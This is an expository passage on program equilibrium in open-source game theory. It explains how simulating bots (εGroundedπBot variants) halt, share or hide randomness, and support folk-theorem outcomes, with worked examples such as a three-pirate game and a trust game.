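| 0% | 0.9 | All | 10 |
| 5% | 0.95 | All | 20 |
| 10% | 1 | All | Infinite |
| 20% | 1.1 | 50% | Infinite |
| 90% | 1.8 | 11% | Infinite |

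The program can therefore run both opponents at most as often as it acts blindly.

When the chance of running both opponents is exactly 10%, every run ends with probability 1, so the payoffs are well defined. But the average length of a run is infinite, because each level of simulation contains one call on average and there are infinitely many levels to add up. About 9% of runs go more than 100 levels deep, compared with about one in 42,000 for a program that never runs both opponents, so these programs would be hard to use on a real computer. At 20%, half of all runs never end, so the payoffs are undefined.

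A program that starts an average of exactly one simulation halts with probability 1 against a copy of itself, unless it starts exactly one simulation every time. The plain copying program does this, so it never halts against a copy of itself.

More opponents make the problem worse. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that running $n$ opponents with probability $1 - ε$ starts $n(1 - ε)$ calls on average. With ten opponents, ε would have to be at least 0.9 to keep this average from exceeding 1.

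The rule assumes that the simulated programs also run simulations. If player 3 submits CooperateBot, each simulation of player 3 ends immediately. The other two programs then form a single chain of calls, as in the two-player game, and halt with probability 1.

### Running one opponent at random

A program can stay within the limit by picking one opponent at random and ignoring the other:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
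otherwise: pick one of the two opponents at random,
           run it with the other two players' code as input,
           and do whatever it does
```

Each run is again a single chain of 1/ε calls on average, and copies of the program always cooperate. Cooper and colleagues show that this also deters defection in the three-player prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose players 2 and 3 submit this program, and player 1 submits one that defects with probability $q$. Let $p$ be the probability that player 2's program defects, which by symmetry is the same for player 3's. Player 2's program runs player 1's with probability $(1-ε)/2$ and player 3's with the same probability, and copies the result, so

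$$p = \frac{1-ε}{2}\,q + \frac{1-ε}{2}\,p, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{1-ε}{1+ε}\,q.$$

When ε = 0.1 and player 1 always defects, players 2 and 3 each defect about 82% of the time, although their programs each simulate player 1's directly in only 45% of cases. The remaining defections occur when, for example, player 2's program simulates player 3's, which has itself responded to player 1.

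Defecting with probability $q$ earns player 1 an extra $q$ and costs player 1 an average of $p$ for each of the other two players. The overall gain is

$$q - 2p = q\left(1 - \frac{2(1-ε)}{1+ε}\right),$$

which is zero or negative exactly when ε ≤ 1/3. Three copies are therefore in equilibrium for any positive ε up to 1/3. At ε = 0.1, a constant defector earns about 2.36 instead of 3. The other two players earn 2 each, the same as if everyone defected. When one of them cooperates blindly, it loses 1 by doing so, but the other gains 1, and both cooperate blindly equally often.

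Cooper and colleagues also mention a circular arrangement where player 1's program runs player 2's, player 2's runs player 3's, and player 3's runs player 1's. If player 1 always defects, player 3's program defects with probability 1 − ε and player 2's with probability $(1-ε)^2$. Player 1 has no reason to defect as long as these two probabilities add up to at least 1, which holds for ε up to about 0.38.

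The circle deters defection slightly better, but the players have to agree on its direction. If player 2's program runs player 3's and player 3's runs player 2's, nobody runs player 1's, so player 1 can defect and earn 4. Random choice avoids this because all three players can submit the same program.

Both arrangements work because a program doesn't need to identify who started defecting. It can punish only by defecting, which takes 1 from each of the other players, whoever was responsible.

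### A game with a targeted punishment

Cooper and colleagues give another three-player game where the punishment has to reach the right player. Its rules are:

- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to anyone else.
- Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on payoffs, or punish player 2 or player 3. Punishing player 2 moves 3 from player 2 to player 3, and punishing player 3 does the reverse.

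If all three cooperate, each gets 6. Player 1's own payoff doesn't depend on player 1's action, so player 1 has no reason to deviate. Players 2 and 3 do, because defecting brings in 8 instead of 3. If player 2 defects, the others can respond in these ways:

| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Player 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
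| Player 3 also defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Player 2 would get 6 by cooperating, so only the combined response deters it from defecting. The same is true of player 3. Players 2 and 3 therefore have to watch each other, and player 1 has to watch both and punish whichever defects first.

If only player 1 ran simulations, the calls wouldn't multiply, and player 1 could run both opponents and see which one defects. But player 1 can reduce the defector's payoff by only 3, so the defector would still earn 8.

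Once players 2 and 3 also respond to each other, a single simulation no longer identifies the culprit. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's and gets "defect". There are two possible explanations:

- Player 2's program defects of its own accord, so player 1 should punish player 2.
- Player 3's program defects of its own accord. The simulated player 2 ran player 3's program, saw the defection and defected in return, so player 1 should punish player 3.

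The simulation returns the same action in both cases. Punishing the wrong player does more harm than failing to punish, because it gives the defector a payoff of 3.

For example, let ε = 0.1 and suppose players 2 and 3 cooperate blindly 10% of the time and otherwise copy each other. Player 1's program cooperates 10% of the time and otherwise runs one of the other two at random, punishing that player if it defects. If player 2 switches to a program that always defects, player 3 defects 90% of the time, which lowers player 2's average payoff by 2.7. Player 1 punishes player 2 in 45% of games and player 3 in 40.5%, so the effects on player 2 almost cancel out, lowering its average payoff by another 0.135. Player 2 still averages about 8.17, well above 6.

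Player 1 could instead always run player 2's program. That would deter player 2, who would earn 5.6 by always defecting. But if player 3 always defected, player 2's program would defect in response 90% of the time, and player 1 would punish player 2 in 81% of games. Player 3 would earn 10.73, including 2.43 that player 1 takes from player 2.

No other division of player 1's simulations solves the problem. Let player 1's program run player 2's with probability $a$ and player 3's with probability $b$, and punish whichever player it sees defecting. Let $r$ be the probability that player 3's program runs player 2's. If player 2 always defects, player 2 gains 5 and loses

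- $3r$ because player 3 defects in response, and
- $3a - 3br$ because of player 1, who punishes player 2 with probability $a$ and player 3 with probability $br$.

To deter player 2, these losses must add up to at least 5, which means

$$a + r(1-b) \ge \tfrac{5}{3}.$$

Since $r$ is at most 1, $a$ must exceed $b$ by at least 2/3. By the same argument for player 3, $b$ must exceed $a$ by at least 2/3, and they can't both be true.

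Cooper and colleagues also rule out the other ways player 1 could respond. If player 1 punishes the player it did *not* see defecting, the same contradiction follows with $a$ and $b$ swapped. If it always punishes player 2, whichever player it saw defecting, it rewards player 3 for defecting, and if it always punishes player 3, it rewards player 2 for defecting. Choosing at random whom to punish doesn't help, because the two punishments cancel out.

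In a repeated game, player 1 could remember who defected first. If player 2 defected in round 5 and player 3 in round 6, player 2 started it, although both may be defecting by round 7. To reconstruct this order, a program has to simulate both players in several earlier rounds, which takes far more than one simulation per call. Cooper and colleagues make this possible by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive, which limits the depth of the whole tree of calls from the start.

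## Programs that share a source of randomness

In the programs so far, every call draws its own random number to decide whether to stop. This works in a single chain of calls, but in a growing tree some branch usually runs forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same list of random numbers. Each program passes a shortened copy of the list to the programs it simulates, so the whole tree stops at the same place in the list. They call a program that does this a correlated εGroundedπBot.

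### How the program works

The program takes three inputs: the other players' programs, an endless sequence `r` of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all players share, and a second endless sequence `x` that is private to each player. It draws no random numbers itself, so the same inputs always produce the same action.

```
CorrelatedεGroundedπBot(other programs, r, x):
    T = how many numbers in r come before the first one below ε
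    for round = 1 to T:
        run every player's program, including this one, on r
            with the first T + 1 − round numbers removed
        record their actions
    play π(all recorded actions)
```

The program's *time step*, T, is the number of earlier rounds it looks back on. If the first number in `r` is below ε, T is 0, and the program makes its opening move without running anything. Otherwise, it applies its policy π to the whole recorded history, including its own past actions.

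Suppose three players use this program with ε = 0.1, and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The fourth number is the first below 0.1, so T = 3:

| Round | Numbers removed | Sequence starts with | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 (simulated) | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 (simulated) | 1 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0 | 0.62 | 3 |

The tree of calls under each real program looks like this:

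- The real program, on time step 3, runs all three programs on time steps 2, 1 and 0, which makes nine calls.
- Each program on time step 2 runs all three on time steps 1 and 0, which makes six calls.
- Each program on time step 1 runs all three on time step 0, which makes three calls.
- Programs on time step 0 run nothing.

Every call goes to a lower time step than the one it came from, so no branch can be more than three calls deep. The tree could go on forever only if the shared sequence never contained a number below 0.1, which has probability zero. By contrast, the three-player program that ran both opponents with separate random numbers finished only 11% of its runs at the same ε.

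As before, a program can't detect that it is being simulated. Removing numbers from the front of a random sequence leaves another random sequence, so a program at time step 2 receives the same kind of input whether the real game is at time step 2 or time step 50.

Because the policy has access to the whole history, the program can use strategies that the original εGroundedπBot could not, such as grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. It can also determine who defected first.

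### Opponents with other thresholds or other designs

The programs halt with probability 1 even if the players choose different values of ε, as long as every value is positive. Cooper and colleagues prove this by counting the shared numbers that come before the first one below ε*, the smallest value that any player uses. Every call lowers this count by at least one, and once it reaches zero, every program makes its opening move.

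They also prove this for the case where one player submits a program of a completely different kind, as long as it meets some conditions. These concern only the calls in which it runs one of the submitted programs against the other submitted programs:

- It never runs itself in this way.
- It passes on the shared sequence with at most $c$ numbers removed from the front, where $c$ is some fixed limit.
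- It directly starts only finitely many such calls, and it halts if they all do.

A further technical condition stops a program from picking out sequences that occur with probability zero. CooperateBot and DefectBot meet all the conditions trivially, and so does a program that runs one opponent on the unchanged sequence and copies the result.

The limit $c$ matters because such a program might remove a low number without reading it. With $c = 1$, a call could reach this program just as a low number comes to the front of the sequence. The program removes that number and runs an εGroundedπBot on the rest, so the simulation continues. But if the next number is also low, the εGroundedπBot reads it and stops. In general, no branch can get past $c + 1$ low numbers in a row, and such a run always occurs eventually. At ε = 0.1, the first pair of adjacent low numbers comes after 110 numbers on average.

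Filan worries that the scheme needs too much coordination, since the world has many public sources of randomness and many ways to turn them into a stopping rule. Oesterheld agrees that this is a drawback compared with the original program, but points out that the programs still halt if players choose somewhat different values of ε. They do, however, lose the link to a repeated game. If the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.15, 0.04, a program with ε = 0.1 is on time step 2 and one with ε = 0.2 is on time step 1, so their counts of the rounds so far differ. This may not affect what they do. For example, if every policy is to cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated, all the programs cooperate whatever their time steps.

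A different stopping rule does far more damage than a different ε. Suppose player 1's program stops at the first number below 0.1, and player 2's, which otherwise works the same way, stops at the first number above 0.9:

1. Unless the sequence starts with a number below 0.1, player 1's program runs player 2's on a sequence that does.
2. Player 2's program doesn't stop at a low number. It looks for the next number above 0.9 and runs player 1's program on the sequence that starts there.
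3. Player 1's program doesn't stop at a high number, so it goes back to step 1.

Player 1's program can therefore halt only if the first shared number is below 0.1, and player 2's only if the same number is above 0.9, so at least one of them always runs forever. The halting result doesn't cover player 2's program, because that program runs itself and has no limit on how many numbers it removes. So the players can choose ε separately, but they have to agree on how to read the sequence.

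### Storing results

The tree always ends, but it can be very large. With three players, a program on time step T starts a tree of $4^T$ calls, including its own. That is 64 calls for T = 3 and 262,144 for T = 9, which is the average value of T when ε = 0.1. About one game in eight reaches time step 20, where the tree has more than a trillion calls.

The average number of calls is in fact infinite. Each additional time step is 0.9 times as likely as the one before but needs 4 times as many calls, so its contribution to the average is 3.6 times as large:

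$$\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} ε(1-ε)^T\, 4^T = \infty \quad\text{if}\quad 4(1-ε) \ge 1.$$

For three copies, this holds for every ε up to 3/4. Cooper and colleagues consider any number of players, whose values of ε may differ. They prove that if at least two players choose an ε below 1/2, the average is infinite for every program with ε below 1.

Nearly all of these calls repeat one another. In the example with T = 3, the tree contains 63 simulated calls, but each runs one of three programs on one of three shortened sequences, so there are only nine different results to compute. *Memoization* avoids the repeated work by storing each result the first time it is computed and looking it up after that. It is simplest for the computer that runs the game to keep the table of results, so that calls made by simulated programs use it too.

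With stored results, three copies need at most 3T simulated calls, or 27 on average at ε = 0.1. The computation then amounts to playing the repeated game forwards, starting with round 1, then playing round 2 with round 1's results in the table, and so on up to the real round.

The policy also takes time to run, and a policy that reads the whole history takes longer in later rounds. If its running time is proportional to the length of the history, the average total time grows roughly as $1/ε^2$, so cutting ε to a tenth multiplies the total by about a hundred. More generally, if the running time is at most proportional to the $k$th power of the length, the average total is at most proportional to $1/ε^{k+1}$. The computation stays manageable for small ε, although it grows faster than the original program's, which was proportional to $1/ε$.

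### Hiding private randomness

The nine results in the example are the same for all players only if they don't depend on the private numbers. A program can't access another player's private sequence, so it has to use its own sequence when it simulates that player. If the simulated program used the private numbers to choose its action, each real program would record a different history, and none of the histories would match what the player did.

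Cooper and colleagues deal with this through *screening*, a special kind of call that returns the symbol R instead of an action if the simulated program reads any of its private numbers. The program can pass its private sequence on to further simulations without triggering R, as long as it doesn't read the numbers itself.

The rule is strict, because a program that reads one private number and then ignores it still produces an R. A fairer test would check whether the number affects the program's action, but no algorithm can decide this for every program. It is easy, however, to check whether a program has read a certain place in memory.

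Screening makes private randomness easy to punish. A program that uses private randomness to defect 1% of the time would usually appear cooperative in a single simulation. With screening, it produces an R every time, even when it would have cooperated.

The punishers may need private numbers too. Suppose they can hurt a player only by guarding whichever of two exits the player uses. The punished program could read a shared number and leave by the other exit, so the punishers have to choose with a private number, which catches the player half the time. Their simulated actions then also appear as R, so policies have to treat the first player to produce an R as the offender, and an R from a player responding to an earlier offence as part of the punishment.

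Filan finds it odd to punish players for using their own randomness. Oesterheld accepts the point and suggests that players might punish this only in games where it can do harm. For example, a thief might pick one of 20 things to steal at random, when the others can stop the theft only by guarding the right one. Passwords are a harder case, because the scheme requires a player to choose one with shared random numbers, so everyone else can work it out. Oesterheld answers that the programs could punish anyone who used it to log in. Filan replies that the players might equally settle on an equilibrium where people do log in.

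### The link to a repeated game

Suppose all players but one submit correlated εGroundedπBots with the same ε, and the remaining player submits any program that halts against them. Cooper and colleagues prove that every player's average payoff is ε times that player's average total in a repeated game. In this repeated game, each round is the last with probability ε, the players receive a common random signal in every round, and they may hide their actions in the way that screening does. The argument runs as follows:

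1. The real round is number T + 1, which has the same distribution as the length of the repeated game.
2. In each simulated round, all the programs read the same shortened sequence. Its first number serves as the common signal for that round.
3. The remaining player's program, however it is written, produces some distribution of actions for each history and signal. It therefore corresponds to a strategy for the repeated game.
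4. The recorded history then has the same distribution as the first T rounds of the repeated game.
5. The real programs all read the full sequence, so their actions all belong to the same final round. A player's average payoff in the final round is ε times the average total, as it was for the original εGroundedπBot.

For the original program, the last step worked only when payoffs were additively separable. In the earlier example, two players who alternated between A and B often failed to match, so player 1 lost about half the payoff from the repeated game. With a shared sequence they always match, and player 1 earns the full 1.53. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a device that shows all players a joint simulation of their game. This device leads to the same repeated game.

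No program can do better than the best strategy in the repeated game, so a set of these programs is in equilibrium if their policies are in equilibrium in that game.

### Which payoffs the programs can reach

Cooper and colleagues use this link to prove a folk theorem. For any list of payoffs that is feasible with correlation and strictly individually rational, correlated εGroundedπBots have an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if ε is small enough.

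The policies in the proof follow a fixed schedule of actions, which the designers choose so that the average payoffs exactly equal the target. The average over the remaining rounds must also stay close to the target at every point. Otherwise, a player whose best rounds were over would have little to lose by deviating. If anyone departs from the schedule or produces an R, the others hold the first offender to the minimax payoff from then on.

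Suppose a player can gain at most $G$ in the round of the offence and then loses at least $L$ on average in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is $(1-ε)/ε$, so the offence doesn't pay as long as

$$G \le L\,\frac{1-ε}{ε}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad ε \le \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Because the payoffs are strictly individually rational, $L$ can be positive, and some ε is always small enough. The table applies the formula to three games from earlier sections, with mutual cooperation as the target and lasting punishment after the first defection:

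| Game | Gain $G$ | Loss $L$ | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three-player game with targeted punishment | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |

The first limit is the usual one for tit for tat. The second is looser than the limit of 1/3 for programs that run one opponent at random, because here both other players respond in every round after the offence.

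No division of single simulations worked in the third game, but Player 1's program now has the whole history, so it can punish whoever defected first. A player who defects gets 11 instead of 6 in that round, but at most 5 in each later round.

Unequal outcomes are also possible. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, no equilibrium where player 2 used an original εGroundedπBot could give player 1 more than 3. Suppose the players want player 1 to cooperate 60% of the time and player 2 to cooperate always, for payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8. They can use the common signal, rather than a fixed schedule, to determine when player 1 may defect. At ε = 0.1, the first shared number lies between 0.1 and 1 in every round except round 1, so player 1 cooperates 60% of the time by cooperating when the number is below 0.64. In round 1 the number is always below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.06 gives the same 60%.

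Player 2's program has the shared numbers for every past round, so it can tell a permitted defection from a forbidden one. If either player breaks the agreement, both defect forever. Player 2 could gain 1 by defecting but would then earn 1 instead of 1.8 in later rounds, so the formula gives $ε \le 0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44. Player 1 has more to lose, and its limit is about 0.71. The agreement is therefore an equilibrium at ε = 0.1.

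Tennenholtz's theorem for programs that compare texts covers payoffs that players can get by randomising independently. Sharing random numbers adds payoffs that require correlation, such as 1.5 each in the game of picking A or B, where the programs can use the common signal as the shared coin. But Tennenholtz's theorem includes outcomes where a player gets exactly the minimax payoff. The new theorem excludes these because its punishment has to make the offender worse off.

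The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Oesterheld tells Filan that a player can do very badly in equilibrium, only slightly better than if everyone else punished them, though game theorists often regard folk theorems as positive results.

### Three pirates and a lawyer

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer. The rules are:

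- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If two or three pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a fair split and everyone gets 9, whatever the remaining pirate does.
- If at most one pirate hires a lawyer and somebody defects, the defector gets 14 and the others get 0. If several pirates defect, only the first two in numerical order get 14.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the other two cooperate, the one who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

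These are some of the outcomes:

| Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 10, 10, 10 |
| Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer | 9, 9, 9 |
| Defects | Defects | Defects | 14, 14, 0 |

Without programs, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because any pirate could get 14 instead of 10 by defecting. Having three lawyers is an equilibrium, because one pirate alone can't undo the fair split, but each pirate then gets 9 rather than 10.

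A lone lawyer has no effect on a defector, so the other two pirates have to hire lawyers at the same time. Defecting in response doesn't help against pirates 1 and 2, because they are always among the first two in numerical order and would keep their 14. The minimax payoff for pirates 1 and 2 is therefore 9. For pirate 3 it is 0, because pirates 1 and 2 can shut pirate 3 out by both defecting. Payoffs of 10 each exceed every pirate's minimax payoff, so the folk theorem applies.

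The equilibrium needs only a simple policy, which is to cooperate if the history contains nothing but cooperation and otherwise hire a lawyer. Suppose pirate 1 submits some other program. There are three cases:

- The program hasn't deviated by the real round, so pirate 1 gets 10.
- It deviates for the first time in the real round. The others still cooperate, and pirate 1 gets at most 14.
- It deviated in an earlier, simulated round. Both other programs have this round in their histories, so both hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9.

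Let $P$ be the probability of the second case. Whichever round the program first deviates in, the game is $(1-ε)/ε$ times as likely to continue past that round as to end there. The third case therefore has probability $P(1-ε)/ε$, and pirate 1's overall gain is at most

$$4P - \frac{1-ε}{ε}\,P.$$

This is zero or negative if ε is at most 1/5, matching the general formula for a gain of 4 and a loss of 1. At ε = 0.1, a pirate who always defects gets 14 in a tenth of games and 9 in the rest, for an average of 9.5. Waiting to defect reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. A pirate who cooperates on time steps 0 to 4 and defects from then on averages about 9.7.

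Private randomness doesn't help either. Suppose pirate 1's program reads a private number and defects 1% of the time. Every simulation of it returns R, so the others hire lawyers in 90% of games. In the remaining 10%, pirate 1 gets 14 in 1% of those games and 10 in the rest. Pirate 1 averages 9.10 overall, which is worse than defecting openly every time.

The equilibrium depends on either both programs responding to a defection or neither doing so. This holds because they read the same random numbers and record the same history. If the programs had only private random numbers, one could detect a defection that the other missed.

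### Where the shared numbers come from

A trusted third party could draw the sequence and give it to all the programs, but only after the players had submitted them. Otherwise, a pirate who saw that the first number was below ε would know that the others were about to make their opening moves, and could submit DefectBot and get 14.

Cooper and colleagues also sketch a method that needs no third party. Each player draws a random sequence and writes it into their program. The programs then add the sequences number by number and drop the whole part of each sum, so that 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.5. If at least one player draws uniformly at random and independently of the rest, the result is uniform whatever the others do. So no player can improve their chances by choosing their sequence carefully, as long as nobody sees the other sequences before submitting. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) had already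 used such draws, which game theorists call *jointly controlled lotteries*, for players whose commitments depend on one another.

Nobody can write an endless sequence into a program, so in practice each player would supply a *seed*, a random string of $k$ bits. The programs combine the seeds bit by bit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of seeds have a 1. For example, the seeds 1011, 0110 and 1100 give 0001. A pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short string into a long sequence that looks random, then produces the shared numbers from the combined seed.

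The players now have to agree on a generator and on where the seed appears in each program, so the programs no longer rely only on running each other. A program also has to replace the seeds in the code it passes to its simulations. Otherwise, a simulated program could recompute the original sequence, find that its own copy starts later, and detect that it is in a simulation.

No agreement can remove one further weakness. Seeds of $k$ bits can produce only $2^k$ different sequences, so one of them leads to the highest possible time step. A program on that time step can't be in a simulation, because only a program on a higher time step could have started it. It can therefore defect without risking punishment.

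Kovarik and colleagues show that a known limit on the number of simulations can prevent cooperation. Suppose their device runs at most three nested simulations, each with probability 0.8. It runs all three in 51% of games, and players who see three simulations know that they are in the real game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation then unravels as it does when players know which round is the last. Some other games allow cooperation even with a known ending.

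With a finite seed, however, a program has to search through the possible seeds to find out whether it has reached the highest time step. With 20 bits and ε = 0.1, there are about a million seeds and the highest time step is around 130. An ordinary computer could find it quickly, but a pirate who defected only there would gain 4 gold pieces in one game out of a million. With 128 bits, the highest time step is around 840, and finding it would require searching more than $10^{38}$ seeds.

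Payoffs in a program game don't count computing time, so a program that carries out this search still earns slightly more than one that cooperates, and the equilibrium is only approximate. Cooper and colleagues expect the search to take too much computing time in practice when $k$ is large, and they leave a full analysis to future work.

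## Programs that can only randomise independently

The folk theorem for correlated εGroundedπBots requires all the programs to read the same random numbers. If the players have no common source, each program has only its own sequence. The same happens if they use different public sources, as Oesterheld points out in a note added to the interview with Filan. Cooper and colleagues propose the uncorrelated εGroundedπBot for this case. It differs from the correlated version only in that it works out its time step from its own random sequence and passes shortened copies of that sequence to the programs it simulates.

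Inside a single program's simulation, all the simulated programs read the same numbers, so the tree of calls still ends, and storing results still keeps the average running time finite. The program doesn't need screening, because the programs it simulates get random numbers only from it. It can also still tell who defected first. Filan wondered whether a program might mistake another player's punishment for an offence, but Oesterheld replied that the simulated history also contains the offence that led to the punishment.

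Each program simulates a different history, so the programs can fail to coordinate. Oesterheld describes these histories as "complete fiction". For example, one program may simulate a game where it and a second player are punishing a third, while the second player's program simulates one where everyone cooperates. The first program then punishes alone in the real game.

### A defection that simulations can miss

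A program that looks back on many rounds can catch even a rare defection. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 10%, independently in each round. With ε = 0.01, another pirate's program finds at least one defection in its simulated history in 91% of games.

Pirate 1 can avoid this by making the same decision in every round. Cooper and colleagues describe a program that does so by reading the number just after the first one below ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.51. The first number below ε is 0.04, so the program reads 0.51. A simulation of an earlier round removes 0.62, or both 0.62 and 0.35, but leaves 0.04 and 0.51. The program therefore reads 0.51 in every round of this history and defects either in all of them or in none.

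If pirate 1 defects with probability $q$ in this way, each of the other programs detects this with probability $q(1-ε)$, because each simulates nothing in a fraction ε of games. This probability never exceeds $q$, however many rounds the program simulates. With ε = 0.01 and $q$ = 10%, it is 9.9%.

The detections are also independent of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the real game. Suppose pirate 1 defects when the number it reads is below 0.75, and the other two cooperate unless their simulated history contains a deviation, in which case they hire a lawyer. One game with ε = 0.1 might go like this:

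| Pirate | Own random numbers | Number after the low one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.71, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.30 | Defects |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.51 | 0.51 | Finds that pirate 1 defected in both simulated rounds, and hires a lawyer |
| 3 | 0.27, 0.08, 0.93 | 0.93 | Finds only cooperation, and cooperates |

A lone lawyer has no effect on a defector, so pirate 1 gets 14 gold pieces and the others get nothing. In pirate 2's simulation, pirate 3 had hired a lawyer too.

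The opposite mistake is also possible. If pirate 1's own number were 0.80 and the other two programs both found defections, pirate 1 would cooperate and the others would hire lawyers. Everyone would get 9 instead of 10, although nobody had defected.

The trick wouldn't work with a shared sequence. All three programs would read the same number, so both of the others would hire lawyers whenever pirate 1 defected, unless the game was on its first time step.

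### The pirates without shared numbers

Mutual cooperation, which gives each pirate 10, was an equilibrium for the correlated programs but isn't one here. To show this, Cooper and colleagues let pirate 1 defect with probability 3/4 and work out what the best punishment could achieve. They assume the case most favourable to the punishers, in which each detects the defection with probability 3/4, the limit as ε approaches zero.

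If the punishment is to hire lawyers, it works only when both of the others detect the defection, which has probability $(3/4)^2 = 9/16$. There are four cases:

| Pirate 1's real action | Both others hire lawyers? | Probability | Pirate 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Yes | 27/64 | 9 |
| Defects | No | 21/64 | 14 |
| Cooperates | Yes | 9/64 | 9 |
| Cooperates | No | 7/64 | 10 |

Pirate 1's average is

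$$\frac{27 \times 9 + 21 \times 14 + 9 \times 9 + 7 \times 10}{64} = 10\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

A third of all games end with a defection that goes unpunished, and in another 14% the lawyers arrive when pirate 1 has cooperated.

The others could instead punish by defecting. Pirate 1 still gets 14 when defecting, but if pirate 1 cooperates, a single defection by either of the others leaves pirate 1 with nothing. Pirate 1 then gets 10 only if neither of them has detected a defection, which has probability $(1/4)^2$. The average is

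$$\frac{3}{4} \times 14 + \frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^2 \times 10 = 10\tfrac{21}{32}.$$

Both averages are above 10, so pirate 1 gains either way. Pirate 1 is deterred even less if pirate 2 punishes by defecting and pirate 3 by hiring a lawyer, because there are never two lawyers, and pirate 1 averages 11.125. Cooper and colleagues prove that no random mixture of the two punishments works better than the more effective one alone. With a positive ε, the others miss more defections, so pirate 1 gains more. At ε = 0.1, pirate 1 averages about 11.18 if the others punish with lawyers and 10.76 if they punish by defecting.

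The choice of 3/4 matters. For a general $q$, pirate 1 averages $10 + 4q - q^2 - 4q^3$ against lawyers and $14q + 10(1-q)^3$ against defection:

| Pirate 1 defects with probability | Average if the others hire lawyers | Average if the others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 75% | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 100% | 9 | 14 |

Defecting is a good punishment for a pirate who mostly cooperates, because the punisher usually catches that pirate cooperating and takes all 10 gold pieces. If a pirate nearly always defects, lawyers are a good punishment, because both of the others nearly always detect the defection. When $q$ is between about 69% and 88%, neither punishment is enough, so knowing $q$ in advance wouldn't help the others.

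### Which payoffs the programs can reach

Cooper and colleagues generalise this reasoning to any game. Suppose the players agree on strategies $s_1, \dots, s_n$, which they carry out independently and which give player $i$ a payoff of $v_i$. Player $i$ then considers deviating with probability $q$ and playing some other strategy $d_i$ when doing so. Each of the other players has a punishment for every action they might detect. Let $S_j(d_i)$ be player $j$'s average punishment for $d_i$. As ε approaches zero, player $i$ earns

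$$W_i(q, d_i, S) = u_i\big((1-q)s_i + q\,d_i,\; \big((1-q)s_j + q\,S_j(d_i)\big)_{j \ne i}\big),$$

where all players randomise independently. So each opponent punishes with probability $q$, whether or not player $i$ has really deviated.

For an equilibrium to exist, the others must have punishments that make every deviation unprofitable, whatever its probability. In symbols, every player $i$ must satisfy

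$$v_i \ge \min_S \max_{q,\, d_i} W_i(q, d_i, S).$$

This condition is necessary but not quite sufficient, because with a positive ε the others detect slightly fewer deviations than the formula assumes. It is sufficient for every deviation to cost player $i$ at least some fixed multiple of its probability. That is, there must be some λ > 0 such that, for every player,

$$v_i \ge \min_S \max_{q,\, d_i} \big[W_i(q, d_i, S) + λq\big].$$

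The published statement subtracts λq, but the proof requires adding it. With a minus sign, the supposedly sufficient condition would be weaker than the necessary one.

As in the correlated case, the programs in the proof follow a fixed schedule of actions. If a player departs from the schedule, the others respond to that player's latest simulated action with the corresponding punishment. When ε is small enough, the schedule closely matches the agreed strategy from any round onwards, and the probability of detection is almost equal to $q$. The margin λq covers the remaining error.

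Checking every $q$ can be laborious, but there is a simpler test for small ones. If $q$ is tiny, two players will almost never depart from the agreement in the same game. The effects of the deviation and the punishments can therefore be worked out one at a time, each with everyone else keeping to the agreement, and then added up:

$$\big[u_i(d_i, s_{-i}) - v_i\big] + \sum_{j \ne i} \big[u_i(s'_j, s_{-j}) - v_i\big].$$

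Here $s'_j$ is player $j$'s punishment. If some deviation makes this total positive whatever punishments the others choose, no uncorrelated εGroundedπBots can support the agreement.

Cooper and colleagues apply the test to a trust game. Player 1 has 3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to 6. Player 2 can be fair and return 4, or be greedy and keep everything:

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
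|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the players agree that player 1 sends and player 2 is fair. Being greedy gains player 2 an extra 4. The only punishment is to keep the money, which costs a fair player 2 just 2. The total is +2, so the agreement fails. If player 2 is greedy a quarter of the time, for example, player 1 keeps the money a quarter of the time, and player 2 averages

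$$\tfrac{3}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} \times 6 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 2\right) = 2.25$$

instead of 2. With shared numbers, the same agreement would be an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3, because player 2 would gain 4 in the round of the offence and lose 2 in every later round.

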